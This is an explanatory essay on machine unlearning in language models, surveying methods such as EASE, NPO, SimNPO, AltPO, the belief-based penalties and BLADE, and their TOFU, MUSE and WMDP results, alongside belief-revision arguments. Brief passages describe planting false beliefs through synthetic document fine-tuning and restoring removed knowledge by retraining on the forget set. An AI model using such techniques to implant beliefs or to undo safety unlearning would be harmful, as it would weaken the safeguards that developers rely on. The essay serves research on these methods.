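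A can be too narrow or too broad. If it contains only "Trieste", the model can still say that Orlovec comes from the city where James Joyce taught English. In one of Cong and colleagues' examples, the forgotten fact was the name of a Taipei-born writer on leadership, and models treated with four existing methods still named her when the question was reworded. But if the company widens A to cover every answer that mentions the Adriatic, it also suppresses statements that the retained data support. Hardly any list of answers will avoid both errors, because the same answer can leak the forgotten fact in reply to one question and be legitimate in reply to another.

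### EASE: subtracting the forget set's contribution

Cong and colleagues propose to avoid choosing A by estimating how much the forget set contributed to each answer. They define this contribution as

Δ(y, q) = log p_D(y | q) − log p_R(y | q)

For "Trieste" it is ln(0.98 / 0.4), or about 0.9. For all other answers combined it is ln(0.02 / 0.6), or about −3.4. Subtracting these from the trained model's log-probabilities gives exactly the retain-only posterior. But calculating them requires p_R, and the only direct way to get p_R is to retrain.

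The method, EASE (Evidence Attribution and Subtraction Estimator), approximates Δ with two small assistant models. A program picks out the forget set's near neighbours, which are the retain examples closest to it in meaning. For Orlovec, these might be facts about other novelists from Trieste. Both assistants start as truncated copies of the trained model, and training changes only a small set of added weights. The deletion assistant learns to reproduce the forget set and its near neighbours, and to make flat, uninformative predictions on the rest of the retain set. The compensation assistant learns to reproduce only the near neighbours, and to make flat predictions on everything else, including the forget set.

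Whenever the system is about to produce a token, it combines the three models' logits, the raw scores that a function called softmax turns into probabilities:

ℓ_EASE = ℓ_D − β⁻ ℓ⁻ + β⁺ ℓ⁺

Here ℓ_D comes from the trained model, ℓ⁻ from the deletion assistant and ℓ⁺ from the compensation assistant. The weights β⁻ and β⁺ are positive, often 0.8. Subtracting ℓ⁻ removes support for the forget set and its neighbours, and adding ℓ⁺ restores it for the neighbours. An earlier method, ULD, subtracts the output of a single assistant and does not compensate for the effect on neighbours.

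If the estimate is off by at most ε for each answer, ignoring any error common to all answers, then the KL divergence from the retain-only posterior is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, every answer's probability is within about 22% of its probability under that posterior. But nobody can measure ε without the retain-only model, so nobody can use this bound to certify a real removal.

The researchers compared EASE with about a dozen other methods on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, using two models and removing 1, 5 or 10% of the data. EASE had the best combined score for forgetting and usefulness in five of the six settings. On the older model, LLaMA-2-7B, it scored 0.67, 0.64 and 0.63, against 0.64, 0.64 and 0.63 for retraining. The 0.67 is a reason to doubt the score, since no method can be better than retraining if retraining is the ideal.

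TOFU's forget quality score is more relevant to the theory because it directly tests whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained one. By this measure, EASE led or tied for the lead when forgetting 1% of the data, but at 5% and 10% at least one rival beat it on both models. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-2-7B at 5%, EASE was closer to the retrained model than ULD (a divergence of 0.016 against 0.050), but the error ranges overlapped.

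The most relevant test of selectivity used 232 questions, each about both a forgotten author and a retained one. EASE's answers overlapped less with the forgotten facts than ULD's did (0.245 against 0.315) and slightly more with the retained ones (0.259 against 0.249). In one example, the user asked which prize a forgotten author had won and whether a retained author had used a pseudonym. A model treated with NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains the model to give forget-set answers lower probability, refused the first part and ignored the second. EASE answered the second part correctly, but it misspelled the forgotten author's name and credited him with an invented prize.

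Retrained models also produce false answers. When prompted for the name of the Taipei-born writer, the retrained model output "Chien-Ming Li" and EASE output "Chien-Ming Lin". EASE is close to its target in this case, but the target seems wrong as a standard of rational belief. A reasoner who gives up a belief does not acquire a new one, whereas these models present a falsehood as fact. If the answer concerned a real person, it could be grounds for a new complaint.

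Results are mixed on MUSE, which uses real news articles and the Harry Potter books. The table gives scores out of 100 from Cong and colleagues, including those for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. By the retain-only standard, a method's scores in the first two columns should match the retrained model's rather than be as low as possible.

| | Recites forgotten text | Answers questions about it | Answers questions on retained text |
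|---|---|---|---|
| News: original model | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| News: retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| News: EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 49.9 |
| News: SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 |
| Books: original model | 99.7 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Books: retrained | 14.5 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| Books: EASE | 11.0 | 6.0 | 57.7 |
| Books: SimNPO | 22.0 | 30.1 | 60.1 |

On news, EASE scores close to a retrained model on questions about the forgotten text. On the books, it scores only 6, while a model that had never trained on them would score 30. EASE is supposed to prevent this kind of over-suppression, but SimNPO, a suppression method, scores much closer to the retrained model on the books.

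EASE also depends heavily on which neighbours it uses. In one test on TOFU, it had a combined score of 0.56 with 40 neighbours, but only 0.23 with 20 and 0.18 with 80. Choosing the 40 from 500 candidates instead of 200 cut the score to 0.22, even though the chosen examples were closer to the forget set. The other settings stayed fixed in these tests, so retuning them might have recovered some of the loss. But a company could only tune them properly if it already knew roughly how the retain-only model behaves.

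EASE makes the correction entirely at inference time, while the model is answering. Running the assistants alongside LLaMA-2-7B takes about 1.56 times as much computation and weight memory as running the model alone. The original weights do not change, so EASE is a form of suppression, and Cong and colleagues do not claim that it erases anything. The deletion assistant learns to reproduce the forget set, so it is another copy of what Orlovec asked the company to forget.

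## Problems in applying belief revision to language models

Once someone has divided the data into a forget set and a retain set, the data determine the answer that EASE estimates. Hase argues that this division does not define the problem. He treats unlearning as belief revision, but replaces AGM's perfect reasoner with a "boundedly rational" one, which has limited reasoning power and can miss what follows from what it knows. Most of his case comes from research on model editing, which changes single facts in a trained model. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) sets out the difficulties of doing this.

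### Which other answers should change

Suppose a model has to unlearn who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020. The forget set would hold sentences stating that it was Boris Johnson, and the retain set perhaps some questions on French geography. Most of what the model knows about Johnson's government would be in neither set. He was in office from July 2019 to September 2022, so a model that remembers those dates can still work out the answer. Hase asks about the deputy prime minister. Nobody formally held that title in 2020, but Dominic Raab stood in while Johnson was in hospital that April, and a model that explains this reveals who the prime minister was.

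Hase's other question, how many men have held the office, is harder. If the model forgets only that Johnson governed in 2020, he still counts because he governed in 2019, and the number stays the same. If it forgets that he was ever prime minister, its answer should become less certain rather than simply drop by one. The model still retains the information that somebody governed in 2020, quite possibly a man who is not otherwise on its list.

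If you learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed way to decide which of these possible worlds is most like ours. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. Denying a true fact usually raises the same problem. If the prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he or she could live at many other addresses, and we would have little reason to prefer one.

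If the aim is to remove data and there is a forget set, the retain-only posterior can determine how the model should answer related questions. Otherwise someone has to choose those answers, and Hase considers such choices "highly subjective".

Researchers usually count every change outside the forget set as damage. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with 352,961 questions at varying distances in meaning from 584 topics related to the WMDP biology questions. With all eight, accuracy fell most on questions near the target and less on those further away. The paper's example of an unwanted effect, that removing virology makes a model worse on allergies, does look like damage. But a test that counts every lost answer against the method would also penalise it when the model forgets Raab's reason for standing in.

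Current methods also seem to change a model's beliefs based more on resemblance than on evidence. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" disrupted a model's recall of superficially similar facts, because the internal activations for such sentences are nearly the same. A rational agent who stopped believing that Paris is the capital of France would have no reason to doubt the capital of another country, but would have to reconsider where the French president works.

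### A request without a reason

Editing datasets typically present a change as a bare pair, such as the input "The Space Needle is in" and the output "London". A person would want to know the source of this claim and the evidence for it. Hase asks why a model should trust a plain, unsourced falsehood, such as the claim that Big Ben is not in London. He cites findings that models learn surprising claims more slowly, and that during fine-tuning they sometimes rely more on data that help them predict later data. If models do weigh their training text this way, an unlearning method has to control how much weight they give it.

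The reason for a request also affects which answers should change. Suppose the model learned Orlovec's birthplace from an interview. If she wants the birthplace removed because it is private, the model can keep what the interview says about her novels. If the interview turns out to be a hoax, everything that depends on it should be removed. The company might well use the sentence about Trieste as the forget set in both cases.

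Hase and colleagues also want a model to accept corrections from people it should trust but resist fine-tuning that would remove its safeguards. They found that evaluations of model editing did not distinguish between the two cases.

### Two ways of being unsure

If someone asks whether Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*, a model can express 95% confidence by answering "Yes" with probability 0.95, or by answering "Yes, I am 95% sure of it" with probability 1. Training the model to express confidence in one of these ways may make the other misleading. If training raises the probability of the longer answer to 1, the probability of its first word, "Yes", is also 1, and anyone who looks only at that number will think the model is certain. If training instead sets the probability of "Yes" to 0.95, the model may still add that it has no doubt.

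Engineers cannot pick one channel and keep to it, because nobody knows which one a given model uses. Hase and colleagues note that training on human feedback encourages models to state their uncertainty in words or leave it out, and can make the raw probabilities less accurate.

If a model gives "Trieste" its retain-only probability of 0.4, four users in ten will read that Orlovec was born there and the others will get some different answer, with no sign of doubt in either case. If the model expresses the same uncertainty in words, every user might get the answer "Possibly Trieste, but I am not sure." This is more honest, but it is worse for Orlovec because every user sees "Trieste".

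Hase also lists semantic entropy, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. It correctly treats "Trieste" and "the city of Trieste" as the same answer. But if the model gives the same hedged sentence every time, the spread is zero and the model looks certain.

### Whether models have beliefs to revise

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems in the preprint and thirteen in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Several of the others also concern what the right answer would be. Editing research had not taken into account that a model's background beliefs affect what a piece of evidence supports. An operator may want a model to accept any correction, but nobody can work out what would follow from some corrections, such as that the moon is made of cheese. Keeping beliefs coherent also takes computation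 that an agent might better use for its task.

Benchmarks also have problems. Even experts may disagree about how strongly one fact supports another, for example how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. Some test items are too vague to be true or false, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck". Nearly all evaluations involve changing true answers to false ones, although in practice people need to correct errors.

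The remaining problems are about whether a model has editable beliefs at all. It may be more like a simulator that imitates whichever author the context suggests, so it's unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, whose contents nobody expects to be consistent. Hase and colleagues think that training on human feedback pushes models towards a single, fairly truthful point of view, but they do not know how far. Even if a model has beliefs, it may never have learned to revise them. Its training text does not change over time, and it is not obvious why a few steps of training on "Cowboy Carter" would rationally update what it knows about Beyoncé.

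Later experiments suggest that how well an implanted fact holds up depends heavily on the method used to implant it. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many news articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume some fact is true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested whether the implanted fact carried over to other contexts, survived challenges and resembled a genuine belief in the model's internal activations. Document training did well on all three tests, while prompting and direct edits to the weights gave shallow or unreliable results. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) similarly found that, when challenged, models abandoned facts supplied in the prompt more easily than facts trained in with 10,000 documents each, even after being trained to accept such prompts.

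So developers can give a model something that behaves like a belief, at least for isolated facts, which are all that *Believe It or Not* tested. Removing one is a different task. A company can generate 10,000 documents that assume Orlovec was born in Vienna, but it is hard to see what kind of document would leave a model with no belief about Orlovec's birthplace.

### Comparing edited models with an ideal reasoner

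To measure how far a model departs from rational revision, you need to know what a rational agent would believe. Hase and colleagues made this possible by building a small artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The sentences covered 100,000 true facts. Some properties depended on others; for example, a person's place of education made certain occupations more likely. They then trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on this text, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts.

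A separate Bayesian model supplied the correct probabilities. In essence, it counts sentences. If K answers are possible, and the corpus gives answer o for a subject n_o times out of N, then

p(o) = (1 + n_o) / (K + N)

In an example with made-up numbers, ten sentences say where Arthur Green studied, and none of them names school S, one of five possible schools. If each school starts with a count of one, the probability that he attended S is 1/15, or about 0.07. An edit saying that he attended S counts as new evidence with a stated weight. A weight of 1,000 sentences raises the probability to 1,001/1,015, or about 0.99. The Bayesian model then predicts his occupation by averaging over the schools. If 70% of those who attended S are politicians, against 10% for every other school, the probability that Green is a politician should rise from about 0.14 to 0.69.

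The researchers then edited the language model by briefly fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 test cases. The table shows results for the edits that should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as what the person's occupation is. "Error" is the average gap between the two models' probabilities.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
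|---|---|---|
| Edited fact: accuracy | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Edited fact: error | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact: accuracy | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Dependent fact: error | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The model learned the edit almost perfectly but hardly ever updated the facts that depended on it. Changing where Grace Stone Coates had studied should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make that update. It also did not come to accept the sentence stating that the new fact "is true". Its answers about other people barely changed. Across all edits, including those with no such consequences, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 0.93 to 0.76.

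The model's error was already 0.34 before any editing, so the edits do not account for all of the final error of 0.59. The model was also tiny and could not properly handle "not" or "and", and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. More importantly for unlearning, every edit replaced one fact with another rather than simply withdrawing it. The same design could test withdrawal if the Bayesian model subtracted the forgotten sentences from its counts, which would give the exact answer based only on the retained sentences.

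### Withdrawing a claim in conversation

Other researchers have tested revision without changing the weights, by giving a model premises in the prompt and then changing them. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, did this with seven models and 2,400 synthetic scenarios based on the AGM postulates. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions. But they systematically violated minimal change by altering more than they needed to, and they gave up unrelated beliefs. Over repeated revisions, they also kept claims the user had retracted. Models trained to reason, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but got worse faster over several. Both date from early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

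*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) came closer to unlearning because its tests only withdraw information. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the user withdraws the priority. Ten open-weight models answered correctly before the withdrawal, but afterwards they chose the right candidate only 46.7% of the time. In the version where the answer should change, they were right 93.1% of the time.

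The models seem to have treated the loss of a reason as the loss of the conclusion. A model would make the same mistake if it dropped "Trieste" along with the forget set, even though the essay on the city's cafés still supports it. Reasoning briefly before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence helped by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks. The pattern did not hold on a task about tracking objects over time, where the models did slightly worse when the answer should change.

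Park and colleagues also fine-tuned some of the models on examples of withdrawal, which improved their accuracy greatly on the same kind of task but only modestly on others. Models can evidently learn something like a rule for giving up beliefs, though so far only a narrow one. The withdrawn premise also stays visible in the prompt, so these tests show how a model reasons about a retraction, not what happens when training changes its weights.

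### Working out the forgotten fact from what remains

At least one unlearning paper had already partly covered ripple effects when Hase remarked in 2025 that he knew of none that dealt with them. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) say that a model has "deeply" unlearned a fact only if nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. If K is the set of facts the model knows and U the set it loses, the target must not be in Ω(K \ U, R), the set of everything that follows from the remaining facts under a set of rules R. This requirement is the AGM postulate of Success applied to a model.

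Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules, for example that if Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child. To forget that Wyatt is her child, the model must also forget either who Camila's husband is or who Wyatt's father is. More than half the facts had at least six different minimal sets of facts whose removal would block every deduction, and forgetting a single fact could require removing more than ten. Wu and colleagues tried four methods on four models. None removed at least 80% of any minimal set while keeping at least 80% of the other facts, even with only one fact to forget. The best result, from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, kept 77% of the other facts. Newer models have the same problem.

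Real knowledge rarely follows strict rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) chose as targets for unlearning 200 facts that each of two models knew from YAGO3-10, a large collection of facts drawn mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts that linked the target's subject to its object in chains of up to three links, and kept those it still affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger model, o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from these facts alone. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 targets.

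In one case, the model had apparently forgotten that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the firm's connection with Brookfield Office Properties and that company's ownership of Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred from these who created Brookfield Place. Fixed rules would miss this inference because it is a good guess rather than a proof.

Wei and colleagues measured success as the fraction by which the judge's rating fell, so a drop from 5 to 4 scores 0.2. Across five unlearning methods and several ways of applying them, the score was usually at least 20% lower when the judge could use related facts than when it considered the target fact alone, and in more than half the settings it was over 30% lower. Some of these percentages exaggerate the effect because the method had barely worked to begin with (one score fell 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007). A more informative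 case is Qwen2.5-7B under a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other facts. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.53, while 85% of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

Forgetting all the supporting facts too can be very destructive. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a set of facts whose removal breaks every chain of inference it can find. Suppose a model must forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It could infer this from their father or from their mother, so it must also forget at least one link through each parent. An algorithm weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set with the lowest total weight, known as a minimum cut. The model's confidence thus supplies the ranking of beliefs that AGM does not specify.

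The test used 100 facts about Harry Potter. These are the results for Gemma4-31B with gradient ascent. The first column shows how much unlearning weakened the known chains of inference.

| What the model had to forget | Chains weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| The target facts | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
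| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The minimum cut is clearly better than removing everything, but it still leaves many chains usable. It worked better on Qwen3.5-27B, where it raised the score under NPO from 0.79 to 0.93, though the share of neighbouring answers that stayed the same fell from 0.89 to 0.78. It was less effective with more targets, averaging 0.92 for 100 facts and 0.73 for 200. It can also cut only the chains that Wang and colleagues find, which covered 93% of the targets on Gemma and 96% on Qwen.

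These scores also do not measure the loss of facts that nobody asked to remove. To hide that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the model may have to forget who Ginny's parents are, which a model trained only on the retained data would still know. This loss may be justified when removing a dangerous recipe, but it is hard to justify for a request to delete data.

Hase's limited reasoner raises the question of who must be unable to make the deduction. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models often fail to combine two facts internally even when they have learned both, particularly if the second step differs from the patterns in their training data. A company might therefore ask its model for the forgotten fact, get no answer and conclude that the fact is gone. But a user can ask for the two supporting facts separately and combine them, or have a stronger model do it. For this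 reason, Wei and colleagues define success relative to an adversary's reasoning power, and a removal that passes a test today could fail against a better reasoner.

### Is unlearning about belief at all?

Hase considers the objection that unlearning has a different aim, such as preventing data leaks, withstanding attacks or filtering content. He answers by quoting Jang and colleagues, who worked on verbatim passages but described their aim as "forgetting specific knowledge represented by sequences of tokens". He also quotes Zhong and colleagues, who wrote about model editing that "changing one fact should cause rippling changes to the model's related beliefs".

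The quotation from Jang and colleagues is weak support, since their test measured only how well the model could reproduce a passage. For a copyrighted novel, the objection seems right. Copyright law would usually require only that a model stop reciting a chapter, even if it could still describe exactly what happens there. Skills do not fit the theory well either. Knowing how to find a flaw in a program is not a sentence that can be accepted or rejected, although many of the facts it relies on can be stated as such sentences.

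For individual facts, Hase has the stronger argument, and concern about leaks strengthens it further. Somebody who deduces Orlovec's birthplace from three innocent answers has learned it just as surely as somebody who asked directly, so a company that cares about leaks has to consider which facts can be deduced from others. It doesn't have to settle whether the model "really" has beliefs, since the deduction works equally well on the contents of a database. But belief revision theory doesn't provide a ready-made list of the answers that should change.

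### Writing the list

The company can write that list itself before anyone runs an unlearning method. For Orlovec, it might look like this, with expected answers that depend on whether she wants her data removed or the fact hidden.

| Question | If the aim is to remove the data | If the aim is to hide the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Orlovec born? | "Trieste" about 40% of the time, because of the essay | "Trieste" no more often than for a comparable novelist |
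| Was she born in a port? | Whatever the essay supports | No better than a guess |
| Which novelists come from Trieste? | Names her less often | Does not name her |
| Where was her brother born? | No change | Changes if the model also knows they were born in the same city |
| What has she written? | No change | No change |
| Which country is Trieste in? | No change | No change |

The questions whose answers should stay the same need as much care as the others. They should include some that closely resemble the target, such as questions about the birthplaces of other novelists, because current methods do the most damage there. Each entry should also list acceptable wording, since "possibly Trieste" may be a good answer when the aim is to remove data but a leak when the aim is to hide the fact. Because people disagree about ripple effects, it would be sensible for two people to fill in the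 table separately and settle their differences before they see any results. For a fact that must stay hidden, the company should also give the model's answers to related questions to a capable reasoner and ask it to work out the birthplace.

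## Training the weights against the forget set

After writing its list of expected answers, the company still has to make the model give them. The usual approach is to train the model a little further with a loss that makes the answers in the forget set less likely. Lowering their probability is easy, but it is hard to do so without damaging the model's other answers.

### A forgetting loss and a retention loss

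Most of these methods minimise a sum of two losses, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out in *Simplicity Prevails*:

total loss = (average of ℓ_f over the forget set) + λ × (average of ℓ_r over the retain set)

The forgetting loss, ℓ_f, falls as the model becomes less likely to give a forget-set answer. The retention loss, ℓ_r, rises if the model gets worse on the retain set. It is usually the ordinary training loss, −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers question x with y. The methods differ mainly in their choice of ℓ_f.

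The experimenter chooses λ, the weight given to retention relative to forgetting. If λ is small, the model may lose other novelists' birthplaces along with Orlovec's, and if it is large, the model may keep hers too. But raising λ does not always weaken forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tried values from 0 to 5 while training a Llama-2-7B model to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. The model's usefulness rose with λ throughout this range. Its answers about the forgotten authors became more like a retrained model's until λ reached 2, then less like a retrained model's as λ rose further. The researchers suggest that the retention loss keeps sentence patterns intact, so the model gives wrong details in normal sentences, much as a retrained model does.

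No term in this sum depends on the retain-only model, so training can push the probability of "Trieste" past the 0.4 that the retained data support. Someone has to stop training at the right moment, which nobody can identify exactly without a retrained model.

### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

Gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues used as a low-compute substitute for retraining, sets ℓ_f = log π(y | x). It is fast and, because it has no retention term, needs only the forget set.

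But log π(y | x) has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "Trieste" from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.001 lowers the loss by another 2.3, even though the model already hardly ever gives that answer.

Each training step also lowers a token's raw score by more as the token becomes less likely. If the token's probability is p, the reduction is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.02 when p is 0.98 but 0.999 when p is 0.001. Training therefore lowers scores most for tokens that the model has already forgotten, and every reduction disturbs weights that other answers depend on.

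Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. When they made a model forget 1% of TOFU, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated quickly. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern that predicts when to stop.

Gradient difference adds the retention loss to gradient ascent. This limits the damage at first, but the total still has no lower limit, because the forgetting loss can keep falling while the retention loss stays finite. Zhang and colleagues ran a small simulation with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep. With or without the retention loss, gradient ascent soon brought the model close to a retrained one on the forgotten examples, but the model kept drifting away from the retrained one on the retained examples.

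Real text can produce the same failure. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) used gradient difference to remove the Harry Potter books from a model with 7 billion weights. The model's score on questions about retained text fell to 0.004, compared with 0.687 for a retrained model.

### How NPO slows down

NPO reduces the push as an answer fades. It comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang and colleagues treated each forget-set answer as a rejected one and left out the preferred one. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

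ℓ_f = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where β is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by the weight

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, NPO starts out behaving exactly like gradient ascent, because r = 1 and so w = 1. When the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, w is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. When it is a hundredth as likely, w is about 0.02.

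One reason to use a smaller β is that r is calculated over the whole answer. If each of an answer's 20 tokens becomes half as likely, r falls to about one in a million. With β = 1, training on that answer would practically stop, even though no single token had changed much. With β = 0.1, the value Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used, w is still 0.4. As β approaches zero, w approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

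Under NPO, the weights keep moving away from their original values, but slowly. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In their TOFU tests, NPO with a retention loss was the only method that made the model forget 10% of the authors convincingly while keeping it useful. NPO-based methods gave reasonable results even at 50%.

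### SimNPO and AltPO

Fan and colleagues found a defect in how NPO compares the model with its original version. Suppose the original model has memorised one passage and typically gives its tokens a probability of 0.9, but barely knows another and gives its tokens 0.3. At the start r = 1 for both, so NPO pushes equally hard on both. It can then lower the second passage's probability far more than necessary while leaving too much of the first in the model.

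SimNPO drops the original model and looks at how likely the answer is now. The formula, as *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives it, is

ℓ_f = −(2/β) log σ(−βs − γ)

Here s is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), and γ is a margin. When γ = 0, the gradient has the same weight as before, but with r replaced by q = e^s, the typical probability of a token. With β = 2.5, the memorised passage starts with a weight of 0.87 and the barely known one with 0.09. Averaging over tokens also keeps long answers from counting for more than short ones. In Fan and colleagues' test on 5% of TOFU, SimNPO came closer to the retrained model than NPO did, especially on strongly memorised answers.

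All these losses lower the probability of one answer without raising the probability of any particular replacement. A model can be trained to answer "I don't know" instead, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way also gave that answer to commonsense questions.

AltPO (alternate preference optimization) instead trains the model to prefer a plausible alternative, such as "Orlovec was born in Graz". It uses the DPO loss, apart from constant factors:

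ℓ_f = −(1/β) log σ(β log r_a − β log r_f)

Here r_a and r_f are the probabilities of the alternative and the forgotten answer, each divided by its probability under the original model. The loss falls as r_a rises relative to r_f. This teaches the model a fluent answer, but someone has to generate an alternative for every question. It is also a revision instead of a contraction, because it replaces the forgotten answer instead of only removing it. When the question is about a real person, this means training the model to state a falsehood about her.

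### When the answer comes back as a paraphrase

Probabilities add up to 1, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that much of the probability moves to close paraphrases, and they call this the squeezing effect. For example, one of TOFU's invented authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in English. NPO lowered the probability of the original sentence stating this from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

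To see why, suppose that after "Orlovec was born in" a model gives "Trieste" a probability of 0.6, "Triest" (the city's German name) 0.3, and all other tokens combined 0.1. When gradient ascent lowers the raw score of "Trieste", it raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "Triest" rises three times as much as the scores of all the remaining tokens combined.

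Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, grouped them by probability, and tracked each group's probability during unlearning. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely alternative answers at first became even more likely. Gradient ascent later damaged the model so badly that these answers became unlikely too, whereas under NPO they stayed likely. The team also had another model judge how similar the answers were in meaning, but the probability curves are better evidence because the judge's instructions contradictorily defined a score of 5 as both successful forgetting and identical meaning.

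Their remedy is to penalise the model's own confident answers, which they call its beliefs, along with the listed one. The token version uses this loss at each position:

ℓ_f = (1 − μ) log p(target) + μ Σ q(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the model's k most probable tokens, and μ sets their share of the penalty. Here q is the model's distribution over those tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. In the Trieste example, with μ = 0.2 and k = 2, the upward push on "Triest" falls from 0.3 to about 0.23. The push is still upward, but Li and colleagues found that over whole training runs, the target and its most likely alternatives both became steadily less likely.

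The sequence version samples several complete answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. This covers rewordings that differ starting with the first word. It also takes longer, and training with more than five samples per question did not fit on an 80 GB GPU.

The table shows results on TOFU for Llama 3.1 8B. Every method used tuned settings and a retention loss. Higher numbers mean more forgetting or more usefulness.

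| | Forgetting, 5% removed | Usefulness, 5% removed | Forgetting, 10% removed | Usefulness, 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Beliefs, token version | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Beliefs, sequence version | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

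At 5% the sequence version is clearly better than NPO, mostly because it keeps the model more useful. At 10% the difference is only 0.01 on each measure.

The gain is larger for hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, the sequence version cut a 7-billion-weight model's biology score from 0.64 to 0.26, which is about chance, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.58 to 0.54. NPO cut the biology score to 0.27, but the general knowledge score fell to 0.44.

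On the Harry Potter books, both versions reduced the scores for recitation and knowledge of the forgotten text to zero, well below a retrained model's. They also cut the score on retained text from 0.69 to 0.39. Penalising every confident answer therefore suits a request to hide a fact better than a request to remove data.

### BLADE: a limit on forgetting and a λ that adjusts itself

BLADE, which appeared in August 2026, sets a point at which forgetting stops. Its forgetting loss for each token is

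ℓ_f = max(0, τ log V − H)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The largest possible entropy is log V. Once H reaches the fraction τ of that maximum, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues set τ to 0.7, which for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. Ordinary sentences are not nearly that unpredictable at every word, which helps explain why BLADE's models sometimes answer forget-set questions with strings that are not language.

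BLADE also replaces the fixed λ. In each round, it takes three quick training steps on retained data and then one slower forgetting step. λ rises if the retention loss is over a set limit and otherwise falls, at a tenth of the rate. In a test on the Harry Potter books, switching off this adjustment of λ lowered the score on retained text from 0.66 to 0.09, while leaving out the three steps on retained data lowered it only to 0.63. Each of these results comes from a single run.

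The training changes only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), so it needs little memory and is easy to undo. Switching off the added weights restores the original model, which can still give Orlovec's birthplace. If a company released the original and added weights separately, that information would still be in the release.

BLADE remained effective under repeated removal requests. Its combined score on BBC news stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four successive removals and a fourfold increase in the amount to forget. PDU, a rival method that also adjusts its penalty during training, did slightly better on a single removal but collapsed after two. Neither method removed the knowledge for good. After one more pass of training on the forget set, BLADE's combined score on TOFU fell by 69% on average, and PDU's by 61%.

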